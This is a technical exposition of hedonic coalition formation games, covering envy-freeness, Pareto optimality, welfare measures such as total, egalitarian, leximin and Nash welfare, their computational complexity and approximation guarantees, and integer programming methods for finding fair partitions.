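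Step 2 makes an exception for players who are alone. To see why, take a four-player version of one of Barrot and Yokoo's examples, with friends worth 4 and enemies −1. Player 1 likes nobody, player 2 likes players 1 and 3, player 3 likes player 2, and player 4 likes player 3. Player 1 reaches nobody, so she ends up alone. Player 2 would like to join her but may not. The algorithm then forms $\{2,3\}$ and adds player 4. The result is $\{1\},\{2,3,4\}$, with utilities $(0,3,3,3)$.

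In additively separable games, we can describe the outcome more simply. We first set aside, one at a time, any player who likes none of the others remaining, and put her in a coalition of her own. We then group the remaining players as in the test for perfect partitions, so that any two linked by a chain of likings are together.

The proof for appreciation-of-friends games is short. Let $R$ be the set of players who remain after the first stage. Each of them likes someone in $R$, and her coalition contains everyone in $R$ she likes, so her utility is at least $n-(n-2) = 2$.

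- **Envy.** Every other coalition with at least two members contains nobody she likes, so a place there would give her negative utility. Taking the place of someone who is alone would give her 0. The players set aside like nobody in $R$, so they have no envy either.
- **Pareto optimality.** Suppose nobody is worse off in $\pi'$. The first player set aside dislikes everyone, so she is alone in $\pi'$. The second can like only the first, so she is alone too, and so on. Each player in $R$ must keep all her friends from $R$, because losing one costs $n$ and getting away from every enemy gains less than that. So $\pi'$ can only merge coalitions, which would add nothing but enemies. Hence $\pi'$ is the same partition.
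- **Individual stability.** A player can gain only by joining someone who was set aside before her, and that person dislikes her.

The partition is also individually rational.

A partition is core stable if no group of players would all gain by forming a coalition of their own. The algorithm does not guarantee this. In the three-player game, players 2 and 3 would each get 3 instead of 2 if they left together. The only core stable partition is $\{1\},\{2,3\}$, in which player 1 envies player 3, so no partition of this game is both core stable and envy-free.

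This conflict disappears if friendship is always mutual. Everyone is then with all her friends, and step 2 never adds anyone. Aziz and Brandl proved that no group of players can move so that at least one of them gains and none of them loses, and Barrot and Yokoo added that the partition is envy-free.

The coalitions can be very large, though. If twenty employees sit in a row and each likes only her neighbours, the algorithm puts all twenty together. The person at the end of the row gets $20 - 18 = 2$, although she would get 20 in a pair with her one friend. The method suits a manager only if she believes that one friend makes up for eighteen people an employee would rather avoid.

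### When enemies come first

Bottom responsiveness looks at the worst coalition a player could form from $X$ instead of the best. Aziz and Brandl state two conditions.

1. If the worst coalition she could form from $X$ is better than the worst she could form from $Y$, she prefers $X$ to $Y$.
2. If some coalition is a worst one for both $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ has at least as many members as $Y$, then $X$ is at least as good for her.

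In an additively separable game, condition 1 means that having fewer or milder dislikes always matters more to a player than having friends. Condition 2 implies that a player assigns the same value to everyone she likes, and that she can value others at zero only if she likes nobody. Aversion-to-enemies games, where a player values each friend at 1 and each enemy at $-n$, satisfy both conditions.

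Barrot and Yokoo state that every bottom responsive game has a Pareto optimal partition without justified envy. Envy is justified if all the remaining members of the envied player's coalition would prefer the envious player in her place. When a bottom responsive game is additively separable, the result follows from individual rationality. In an individually rational partition of such a game, nobody is with anyone she dislikes. The envied player's partners therefore value her as highly as they value anyone, so they cannot prefer a replacement. Nobody envies a player who is alone, because nobody has negative utility. Every individually rational partition is thus free of justified envy, and every such game has an individually rational partition that is also Pareto optimal.

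For example, suppose player 1 is friends with players 2 and 3, who are enemies. Friends value each other at 1 and enemies value each other at −3. In the Pareto optimal partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, player 3 envies player 2, but this envy is not justified because player 1 values both at 1.

Barrot and Yokoo's theorem also covers games without additive valuations. They omit the proof, but we can derive it from Aziz and Brandl's theorem that every bottom responsive game has a core stable partition. If we start from such a partition and make Pareto improvements until none is left, the final partition is Pareto optimal and still core stable, because any group that would gain by leaving it would also have gained by leaving the original. A core stable partition has no justified envy, since the envious player and the members who would welcome her could all gain by forming a coalition. This argument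 works in any hedonic game with a core stable partition.

Finding a partition that is both Pareto optimal and individually rational is NP-hard in aversion-to-enemies games, even though one is guaranteed to exist, so a planner would need integer programming for larger games. The guarantee is also modest, because every individually rational partition in these games is already justified envy-free.

Even a slightly stronger condition, that no envy is weakly justified, can be impossible to meet. This happens if the example gains a disliked outsider, player 4, and enemies are worth −4. If players 1, 2 and 3 are together, players 2 and 3 have justified envy of player 4. If player 1 is with only one of her friends, the other friend's envy is weakly justified. So no Pareto optimal partition of this game is free of weakly justified envy, although friendship is mutual and no valuation is zero.

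### Justified envy in symmetric games

Symmetry alone guarantees less than bottom responsiveness. Barrot and Yokoo state that a symmetric game may have no Pareto optimal partition without justified envy. They give an example with nine players but not the argument. The positive valuations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
&v(1,2)=8,\quad v(2,3)=7,\quad v(2,4)=4,\quad v(3,4)=2,\\
&v(3,5)=6,\quad v(4,5)=3,\quad v(4,6)=4,\quad v(5,6)=2,\\
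&v(5,7)=v(6,7)=v(3,8)=v(5,8)=1,
\end{aligned}
$$

and every other pair has a valuation of −10.

Player 9 is another disliked outsider. Envy of a player who is alone is always justified, so the partition we want must be individually rational. It therefore cannot put two players with a valuation of −10 together. To offset the −10, a player would need positive valuations that add up to at least 10, and only players 2, 3, 4 and 5 have these. Among them, the only pair with a valuation of −10 is players 2 and 5. In a coalition with player 2, player 5 could have at most players 3 and 4 as friends, which would give her $6 + 3 - 10 = -1$.

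That leaves few possibilities, and each one fails.

| The partition contains | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| {2} | Pairing players 1 and 2 is a Pareto improvement. |
| {2,3} or {2,4} | Player 1 has justified envy of player 2's partner (0 to 8). |
| {2,3,4} and {5,6,7} | Player 4 has justified envy of player 7 (6 to 7). |
| {2,3,4} and {5,8} | Player 6 has justified envy of player 8 (at most 1 to 2). |
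| {2,3,4} and {5}, {5,6} or {5,7} | Adding player 8, 7 or 6, respectively, is a Pareto improvement. |
| {1,2} and {3,4,5} | Player 2 has justified envy of player 5 (8 to 11). |
| {1,2} and {3,5,8} | Player 4 has justified envy of player 8 (at most 4 to 5). |
| {1,2} and {3,4} or {3,8} | Player 5 has justified envy of player 3's partner (at most 5 to 6). |
| {1,2} and {3,5} | Adding player 8 is a Pareto improvement. |
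| {1,2} and {3} | Putting player 3 with player 8, and with player 5 if she is there, is a Pareto improvement. |

No valuation in this game is zero, so strict, symmetric preferences don't guarantee a solution even for the weakest of the three envy conditions. Barrot and Yokoo left the complexity of such questions to future work and expected them to be as hard as $\Sigma_2^p$.

### Envy-freeness and Nash stability

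Envy-freeness can also conflict with Nash stability, where nobody wants to join another coalition or be alone. Every symmetric game has a Nash stable partition, but Aziz and colleagues showed that it may not have one that is also envy-free. In their three-player example with values 3, 3 and −7, neither of the two envy-free partitions is Nash stable. Players 2 and 3 would leave the coalition of all players, and player 1 would join another player if all were alone. Aziz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a symmetric game has a partition with both properties is NP-complete. Both properties can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is not $\Sigma_2^p$-complete unless the two classes coincide. Barrot and Yokoo showed that it remains NP-complete for the weaker requirements of individual stability and justified envy-freeness. The smallest symmetric game without a partition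 that meets both weaker requirements has six players.

### Coalitions of fixed size

Many planners can neither put everyone in one group nor leave everyone alone. Envy may then be unavoidable, even if nobody dislikes anyone. *Balanced and Fair Partitioning of Friends* (Deligkas, Eiben et al., 2025) gives an example with three players who must be split into a pair and one player alone. Player 2 is friends with players 1 and 3, who are indifferent to each other. If player 2 is alone, she envies both others. If player 1 or 3 is alone, she envies the one who is with player 2.

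McKay and colleagues classified the case where every coalition must have exactly three members. Zero has no special meaning in their model, because adding 1 to every valuation raises every utility by 2 and changes no comparison. A result for valuations of 0 and 1 therefore also holds for 1 and 2, so strict preferences make nothing easier here.

| Condition | Valuations | Always possible? | Finding a solution |
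|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free or weakly justified envy-free | symmetric, 0 or 1, at most two friends each | no | polynomial time |
| Envy-free or weakly justified envy-free | symmetric, 0 or 1, at most three friends each | no | NP-hard |
| Justified envy-free | 0 or 1 | yes | polynomial time |
| Justified envy-free | 0, 1 or 2 | no | NP-hard |
| Justified envy-free | symmetric, any whole numbers | no | NP-hard |

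When nobody has more than two friends, the friendships form separate paths and cycles. Everyone who has a friend must be with at least one, since otherwise she would envy someone who is. A path or cycle whose length is a multiple of three can be cut into triples. One with 2, 5, 8 and so on players leaves a pair, which needs a friendless player to complete the triple. One with 4, 7, 10 and so on leaves two pairs and needs two such players. An envy-free partition exists exactly when there are enough friendless players to fill all these places. For example, a path of four players and two friendless players can form two triples without envy, but this would be impossible if the two friendless players were instead friends with each other.

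Other papers fix the number of groups and require their sizes to differ by at most one. *Partitioning Friends Fairly* (Li, Micha and colleagues, 2023) assumes that friendship is mutual and that a player's utility is the number of friends in her group. It calls a partition EF-$r$ if no player can gain more than $r$ friends by taking another player's place.

Even EF-1 may be impossible with two groups. Suppose nine players are divided into three sets of three, and each player is friends with exactly the six players outside her own set. If they are split into groups of four and five, at least two players in the group of four come from the same set. If the third member of that set is in the group of five, each of the two has two friends in her own group but would have four if she took the third member's place. If all three are in the group of four, each has one friend there but would have four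 if she took the place of anyone in the group of five.

For any number $k$ of groups, Li and colleagues showed how to find a partition in polynomial time in which the possible gain is at most of order $\sqrt{(n/k)\ln k}$. They conjectured that EF-2 is always possible. Shah and Viswanathan (2026), in *Improved Fair Graph Partitions*, replaced the number of players by the largest number of friends anyone has, $\Delta$, and obtained a bound of order

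$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{k}\ln(k\Delta)} + \ln(k\Delta).$$

The method divides the players into blocks of $k$ and randomly assigns the members of each block to different groups. This spreads each player's friends almost evenly over the groups, so no other group looks much better to her than her own.

The bound is useful only for large networks. If people have up to 1,000 friends and there are four groups, the constants in the proof limit the gain to about 349 friends. For twenty employees with at most ten friends each and four teams, the limit is about 36, which is above the maximum possible gain of ten.

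Spreading friends evenly can also be very inefficient. Suppose twenty employees form two circles of ten mutual friends, and the manager needs two teams of ten. If each team has five people from each circle, everyone has four friends in her team and could gain at most one more by taking someone else's place. Making each circle a team gives everyone nine friends and causes no envy.

For friendship networks without cycles (trees), near envy-freeness is compatible with Pareto optimality among partitions of the required sizes. Li and colleagues give a fast algorithm that always achieves EF-1, but its result can be bad for everyone. If six players in a row must form three pairs, it produces $\{1,4\},\{2,5\},\{3,6\}$, in which nobody has a friend, although $\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\{5,6\}$ gives everyone one. They also prove that on a tree, every permitted partition with the largest total utility, which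 is always Pareto optimal, is EF-1. Finding such a partition takes polynomial time for two groups but is NP-hard when the number of groups is part of the input.

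## Using welfare measures to pick a fair Pareto optimal partition

Some games have no partition that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free. Others have several, and the planner has to choose among them. Ranking partitions by a welfare measure works in both cases, because a game has finitely many partitions and at least one of them must rank highest. To choose a measure, the planner has to decide how much one player's gain counts against another's loss.

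### Which optima are Pareto optimal and individually rational

A Pareto improvement never lowers a partition's total utility, egalitarian welfare (the lowest utility), leximin rank or Nash welfare. As with thresholds, repeated improvements therefore lead from any optimum for one of these measures to one that is also Pareto optimal. But a solver may return any optimum, so it matters whether all of them are Pareto optimal.

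In symmetric games, a partition that maximizes total utility meets every player's min-max threshold. Because that threshold is never below 0, the partition is also individually rational.

Without symmetry, maximizing total utility can leave a player worse off than they would be alone. If $v_1(2) = 3$ and $v_2(1) = -1$, the total is 2 when the players are together and 0 when they are apart, so the optimum leaves player 2 with −1. Pagano and Schlenga note that replacing both valuations with their average, here 1, doesn't change any partition's total. The total therefore can't be used to tell which player is worse off.

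An egalitarian optimum is always individually rational, but another partition may dominate it. In the three-player game with values 3, 3 and −7, leaving everyone alone is an egalitarian optimum but is dominated. A planner can avoid this by finding the highest achievable minimum utility $s$, then choosing a partition with the largest total utility among those that give everyone at least $s$. No partition dominates the result, because one that did would also give everyone at least $s$ and have a larger total.

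Every leximin optimum is Pareto optimal, as shown earlier. It is also individually rational, because it has the highest possible minimum utility, which is at least 0.

Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities, is defined only for individually rational partitions. If its maximum is positive, any partition that attains it is Pareto optimal. Every agent has positive utility in such a partition, so raising one agent's utility without lowering another's would increase the product. If the maximum is 0, all individually rational partitions tie, including any that are dominated.

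Pagano and Schlenga suggest leaving players who like nobody out of the product. This handles an outsider who dislikes everyone, but not the three-player game, where players 2 and 3 both like player 1 and one of them has to be alone. Another way to break the tie is to maximize the number of players with positive utility, then the product of those players' utilities. In the three-player game, $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ and $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ then tie with a product of 9. But if player 2 doubles her valuations, the product for $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ becomes 18, so she gets the partition she prefers just by reporting larger numbers, a problem Nash welfare is supposed to avoid.

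Aziz and colleagues also considered the utility of the best-off player, which is easy to maximize. We find the player whose positive valuations have the largest sum, put her with everyone she likes, and put all the others in a second coalition. The others may be very unhappy. Under strict preferences, running serial dictatorship with that player first produces a Pareto optimal partition that gives her the same utility.

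The table applies all five measures to the three-player game and to the four-player game with values 2, 1 and −10.

| Measure | Every optimum Pareto optimal? | Every optimum individually rational? | Optima with three players | Optima with four players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | yes | if the game is symmetric | {1,2}, {3} and {1,3}, {2} | {1,2}, {3,4} |
| Egalitarian welfare | no | yes | the same two, and everyone alone | {1,2}, {3,4} |
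| Leximin | yes | yes | {1,2}, {3} and {1,3}, {2} | {1,2}, {3,4} |
| Nash welfare | if it is positive | yes | the same two, and everyone alone | {1,2}, {3,4} |
| Best-off player's utility | no | no | {1,2,3} | any three together, the fourth alone |

In the four-player game, serial dictatorship does not produce $\{1,2\},\{3,4\}$ under any order of the players, even though that partition is the only optimum for four of the measures. It produces exactly the four partitions that maximize the best-off player's utility.

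### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure matters more than it appears to in these two games. An example is an aversion-to-enemies game with six players, where friends value each other at 1 and enemies at −6. Players 1 to 5 are all friends with one another, and player 6 is friends only with players 1 and 2.

| Partition | Utilities of players 1 to 6 | Total | Lowest | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
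| {1,2,3,4,5}, {6} | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| {2,3,4,5}, {1,6} | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 14 | 1 | 2.08 |
| {3,4,5}, {1,2,6} | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The partition in the top row has the largest total, the one in the middle row has the highest Nash welfare (tied with the same partition with players 1 and 2 swapped), and the one in the bottom row is the leximin optimum. All three are Pareto optimal and individually rational.

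Nash welfare is higher for groups of four and two than for two groups of three, which may seem odd because economists often praise it for balancing fairness and efficiency. Pagano and Schlenga proved that this result is typical of aversion-to-enemies games. Suppose everyone has positive utility and a player leaves a group of at least three for another group that is at least as large and consists entirely of her friends. If she is welcome there, Nash welfare rises, as it does when player 2 moves from $\{1,2,6\}$ to $\{3,4,5\}$.

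The Nash optimum is also the only one of the three partitions with envy. Player 1 gets 1 but would get 3 in player 3's place. So a planner who cares about envy should look for envy-free partitions before applying a welfare measure.

Player 1 would also gain by joining players 2 to 5, who would welcome her, but player 6 would then be alone. Pagano and Schlenga showed that in a symmetric game where everyone has positive utility, any player who gains by moving makes at least one member of her old group worse off. If nobody minded her leaving, none of her partners could value her above zero. By symmetry, she would value none of them above zero, so her utility could not be positive. A positive Nash optimum is therefore stable if players need the consent of the group they leave.

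### How much total utility a Pareto optimal partition can lose

A planner might hope that any Pareto optimal partition has a reasonably large total. Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini (2016), in *Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games*, measured how badly this hope can fail. Their price of Pareto optimality is the largest possible total divided by the smallest total of any Pareto optimal partition:

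$$\text{PPO} = \max_{\pi \text{ Pareto optimal}} \; \frac{\sum_{i} u_i(\pi^*)}{\sum_{i} u_i(\pi)},$$

where $\pi^*$ has the largest total. If some Pareto optimal partition has a total of 0 or less, they set the price to infinity. (This is too harsh when the largest total is itself 0, as when everyone dislikes everyone, because nothing is then lost.) They interpret the price as the most that a society can lose by refusing every change that harms one of its members.

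In additively separable games, the price can be infinite even with three players and symmetric preferences. In the three-player game, the largest total is 6, but the Pareto optimal partition $\{1,2,3\}$ has a total of −2. In the four-player game, the figures are 8 and −14. Neither game contains a zero valuation, so requiring strict preferences does not keep the price finite.

Also requiring individual rationality keeps the total utility from being negative, but the total can still be arbitrarily far below the maximum. In a symmetric game with $v(1,2) = 1$, $v(1,3) = M$ and $v(2,3) = -10M$, where $M$ is large, the partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ is individually rational. It is also Pareto optimal because player 2 does worse in every other partition. Its total is only 2, while the total for $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ is $2M$.

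Elkind and colleagues found two cases in which every Pareto optimal partition has the largest possible total utility. One is when no valuation is negative. If a player likes someone in a different coalition, merging the two coalitions helps that player and harms nobody, so a Pareto optimal partition must already have them together.

The other case is when the game is symmetric and the pairs with nonzero valuations form a network without cycles. We can split each coalition into its connected parts without changing anyone's utility. Any two parts then have at most one link between them, so if two players who like each other are in different parts, merging those parts helps both and affects nobody else. Similarly, if two players who dislike each other are in the same part, cutting it at their link helps both. A Pareto optimal partition therefore gives players the benefit of every positive link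 and the harm of no negative link. This result doesn't apply under strict preferences with three or more players, because every pair is then linked and the network contains a triangle.

### Total utility and correlation clustering

A planner who wants a large total has to maximize it directly, which Aziz and colleagues proved is NP-hard. Their reduction is from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a weighted network in two so that the links between the parts have the greatest total weight. In their game, two special players strongly dislike each other but like everyone else and are liked in return, so the best partition has exactly two coalitions. The remaining players dislike one another by the weight of the link between them, so the best partition also maximizes the weight of the links it cuts. Unlinked players value each other at zero, but the problem is also NP-hard for strict symmetric games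 where every valuation is 1 or −1.

That version is the same as a problem in data analysis called correlation clustering. There, an analyst labels each pair of items "similar" or "different" and looks for the grouping that agrees with as many labels as possible. If we treat friends as similar and enemies as different, and write $E$ for the number of enemy pairs, the number of agreements is

$$\text{friend pairs together} + (E - \text{enemy pairs together}) = E + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} u_i(\pi).$$

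Since $E$ is the same for every partition, the partition with the most agreements also has the largest total utility. Bullinger and colleagues showed that this equivalence holds for all valuations if the agreements are weighted accordingly.

The equivalence holds only for exact optima. Suppose twenty employees include one pair of friends, and the other 189 pairs are enemies. Putting each employee in a separate group agrees with 189 of the 190 labels, so it is a nearly perfect clustering, but its total utility is 0 and the maximum is 2.

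This difficulty disappears if all the valuations sum to at least 0. The total is then the clustering score plus a nonnegative constant, so a partition whose score is within some factor of the best also has a total within that factor. Bullinger and colleagues used this to adapt a clustering algorithm by Charikar and Wirth. Their randomized algorithm finds a partition whose expected total is within a factor of order $\log n$ of the maximum, whether or not any valuations are 0.

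The algorithm considers only partitions into two coalitions, but this reduces the achievable welfare by at most a factor of 2. Let $W$ be the sum of valuations inside the coalitions of the best partition and $A$ the sum across them. If we assign each coalition to one of two groups by a fair coin toss, the expected sum inside the groups is $W + A/2$, which is at least $W/2$ because $W + A \ge 0$.

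The three-player and four-player games don't meet the condition because their valuations add up to −2 and −28. The guarantees for such games are much worse. Bullinger and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the largest total, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. This holds for symmetric valuations of 1, 0 and $-v$, for any fixed $v \ge 1$.

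They then removed the zeros for $v = 1$. If two players value each other at 0, changing one valuation to 1 and the other to −1 leaves every total unchanged. The result therefore also covers strict games with valuations of 1 and −1, though not symmetric ones. For symmetric games with these valuations, it is still open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a constant factor.

A simple method that comes close to the limit of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is to pair the players so that total utility is as large as possible, leaving some alone if necessary. Standard matching algorithms find such a pairing quickly. With twenty players, the 190 possible pairs can be divided into 19 rounds of ten, as in a round-robin tournament. The liked pairs inside the best partition are spread over these rounds, so at least one round contains at least $1/19$ of their value. The best pairing therefore achieves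 at least $1/19$ of the largest total utility.

These limits concern the worst case. Bullinger and colleagues also studied random aversion-to-enemies games, where each pair is compatible with a fixed probability. With high probability, building groups of mutual friends one player at a time comes within a constant factor of the largest total welfare. They obtained similar results for a team-building model in which people with the same role, such as two project managers, can't share a team. The factor is constant if people with different roles rarely clash, and of order $\log n$ if they clash with a fixed probability.

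### Raising the lowest utility

Aziz and colleagues proved that maximizing egalitarian welfare is NP-hard by a reduction from machine scheduling. The scheduling problem is to assign jobs with processing times $p_j$ to $m$ identical machines so that the machine with the least work has as much as possible. Let $P$ be the sum of all processing times. The game has one player for each machine and one for each job.

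- A machine player values job player $j$ at $p_j$ and every other machine player at $-(P+1)$.
- A job player values every machine player at $P$ and the other job players at 0.

Suppose there are at least as many jobs as machines. Every player can then have positive utility, so every player does in an optimal partition. Two machine players in the same coalition would get at most $P - (P+1) = -1$ each, so they must be in different coalitions. A job player without a machine player would get 0, so each job player must share a coalition with one. The partition therefore describes a schedule. Job players get $P$ and no machine player gets more, so the lowest utility is the workload of the least busy machine.

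For example, take two machines and jobs of lengths 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. If we put 5 and 4 on one machine and the three short jobs on the other, the lowest utility is 9. If we instead assign the jobs in the order listed, each to the less busy machine, the workloads are 8 and 10.

This proof doesn't cover strict games, because the job players are indifferent to one another, but it is easy to repair. Suppose job players value one another at 1 instead of 0. Those without a machine player can then have positive utility together, but moving them all to one machine player's coalition harms nobody, so the highest possible minimum utility is still the largest workload the least busy machine can have.

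Finding a leximin optimal partition is at least as hard as maximizing egalitarian welfare, because every leximin optimal partition does so. For symmetric games, the hardness also follows from Bullinger's theorem that it is hard to find a partition that is Pareto optimal and individually rational, because every leximin optimal partition has both properties.

### Guarantees for friends and enemies

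In aversion-to-enemies and appreciation-of-friends games, each agent considers every other agent either a friend or an enemy, so preferences are strict. The December 2025 paper *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* and the work of Pagano and Schlenga give guarantees for these games. In the table, a guarantee of $c$ means a polynomial-time algorithm always achieves at least $1/c$ of the maximum.

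| Games | Measure | Difficulty | Best guarantee reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to enemies | Egalitarian | no guarantee of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ unless P = NP | $n-1$ |
| Aversion to enemies | Nash | NP-hard | $n-1$ |
| Appreciation of friends | Egalitarian | NP-hard | $2 - 6/(n+3)$ if everyone has at least two friends, otherwise $n/2$ |
| Appreciation of friends, symmetric | Egalitarian | NP-hard | $2 - 4/(n+2)$ |
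| Appreciation of friends, symmetric | Nash | open | $2n$ |

Both guarantees of $n-1$ come from splitting everyone into pairs and triangles of mutual friends, which a polynomial-time algorithm can do whenever everyone can have a positive utility. This split gives everyone at least 1, and nobody can get more than $n-1$ in any partition, so it achieves at least $1/(n-1)$ of the maximum for both measures, or one nineteenth for twenty employees. If there is no such split, the maximum is 0 for both measures, and putting each person in their own group achieves it.

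For egalitarian welfare, the guarantee can't be improved much. The proof starts from the problem of dividing a network into as few groups of mutual friends as possible, which is hard even to approximate. It doubles the number of players by adding newcomers who are friends with everyone. If the original players need only a few groups, the newcomers can fill up the small ones, so that every group is large. Conversely, a partition in which every group is large can't have many groups. An algorithm that approximated egalitarian welfare well would therefore also approximate the minimum number of groups well. Pagano and Schlenga leave open whether a better guarantee is possible for Nash welfare.

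Appreciation-of-friends games allow a much better egalitarian guarantee, because keeping a player with all her friends matters more than avoiding enemies. The basic method forms the same groups as the test for perfect partitions. A player with at least two friends loses less than half of her maximum possible utility to enemies, but a player with only one friend can lose almost all of it.

The twenty employees in a row who like only their neighbours are a worst case for this method. The two at the ends get 2 each, whereas ten pairs would give everyone 20, so the method achieves one tenth of the maximum, exactly matching its guarantee of $n/2$. The algorithm for symmetric games avoids this by first grouping each player who has one friend with that friend and then placing everyone else. With twenty players, it always achieves at least 55% of the maximum.

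For Nash welfare in symmetric appreciation-of-friends games, Pagano and Schlenga start with as many pairs and triangles of friends as possible and then let some players move to coalitions they prefer, as long as nobody is left with a utility of 0. They prove that a player who ends up with less than $n/2$ would also get less than $n/2$ in the optimal partition. Since everyone gets at least 2, such a player's utility in the optimal partition is at most $n/4$ times what she gets. The other players get at least $n/2$ and can't get more than $n^2$, so for them the factor is at most $2n$.

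Pagano and Schlenga write that, as far as they know, the complexity of the other standard welfare measures is also open for appreciation-of-friends games. But the December 2025 paper proves NP-hardness for egalitarian welfare, even when friendship is mutual, and reports the same for total utility.

For additively separable games in general, Pagano and Schlenga proved that approximating the maximum Nash welfare within any factor smaller than 1.0000759 is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, then, no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, though a partition that falls short by less than 0.008% would satisfy most planners. The proof uses games in which workers are assigned to firms and value one another at 0, so it doesn't cover strict games.

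### Small coalitions and exact solutions

Nash welfare is easy to maximize if no coalition may have more than two members. Everyone must be in a pair to have a positive utility, and a pair contributes $v_i(j)\,v_j(i)$ to the product. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of

$$\log\big(v_i(j)\,v_j(i)\big)$$

over the chosen pairs, which a matching algorithm does in polynomial time. This works under both strict and weak preferences.

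When the size limit is fixed at three or more, the problem is NP-hard, even for symmetric games with only two valuations, such as 1 and −1. In aversion-to-enemies games with a size limit of $s$, the split into pairs and triangles guarantees $1/(s-1)$ of the maximum.

Limiting the number of coalitions has a similar effect in aversion-to-enemies games. With at most three coalitions, it is NP-complete to decide whether everyone can have a positive utility. With at most two, enemies must be in different coalitions, which leaves few choices, and Pagano and Schlenga make the smaller coalition as small as possible. Their algorithm needs a small correction. If players 1 and 2 are enemies and players 3 and 4 are friends with everyone, it produces $\{1\},\{2,3,4\}$, with a Nash welfare of 0, although $\{1,3\},\{2,4\}$ has a Nash welfare of 1. When the smaller coalition has one member, the algorithm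 should move a player with no enemies into it, if such a player exists and the other coalition would still have at least two members.

An approximately optimal partition need not be Pareto optimal. The integer program for checking Pareto optimality can find a Pareto optimal partition in which no one is worse off, so the new partition keeps whatever guarantee the original had.

For moderate-sized games, a planner can skip the approximation and add a welfare measure to the same program.

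- **Total utility.** We drop the constraints that protect players from losses, or require only that every utility be at least 0.
- **Egalitarian welfare.** We add a variable $s$, require $u_i \ge s$ for every player, and maximize $s$. A second run then maximizes the total with $s$ fixed, which makes the result Pareto optimal.
- **Leximin.** After finding the highest minimum, we minimize the number of players who get exactly that much. We then raise the lowest utility among the others, and repeat. There are at most $n$ levels.
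- **Nash welfare.** The logarithm isn't linear, but this causes no error if all valuations are whole numbers. We require $u_i \ge 1$ and maximize the sum of variables $t_i$ subject to

$$t_i \le \ln k + \big(\ln(k+1) - \ln k\big)(u_i - k) \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, \dots$$

These lines connect neighbouring points on the logarithm's curve, so the largest possible $t_i$ is exactly $\ln u_i$ whenever $u_i$ is a whole number. If 20 employees score one another from −10 to 10, each can get at most 190, so the program needs 189 of these constraints per employee, or 3,780 in total. If the program has no solution, at least one employee must get 0, and the planner needs another measure.
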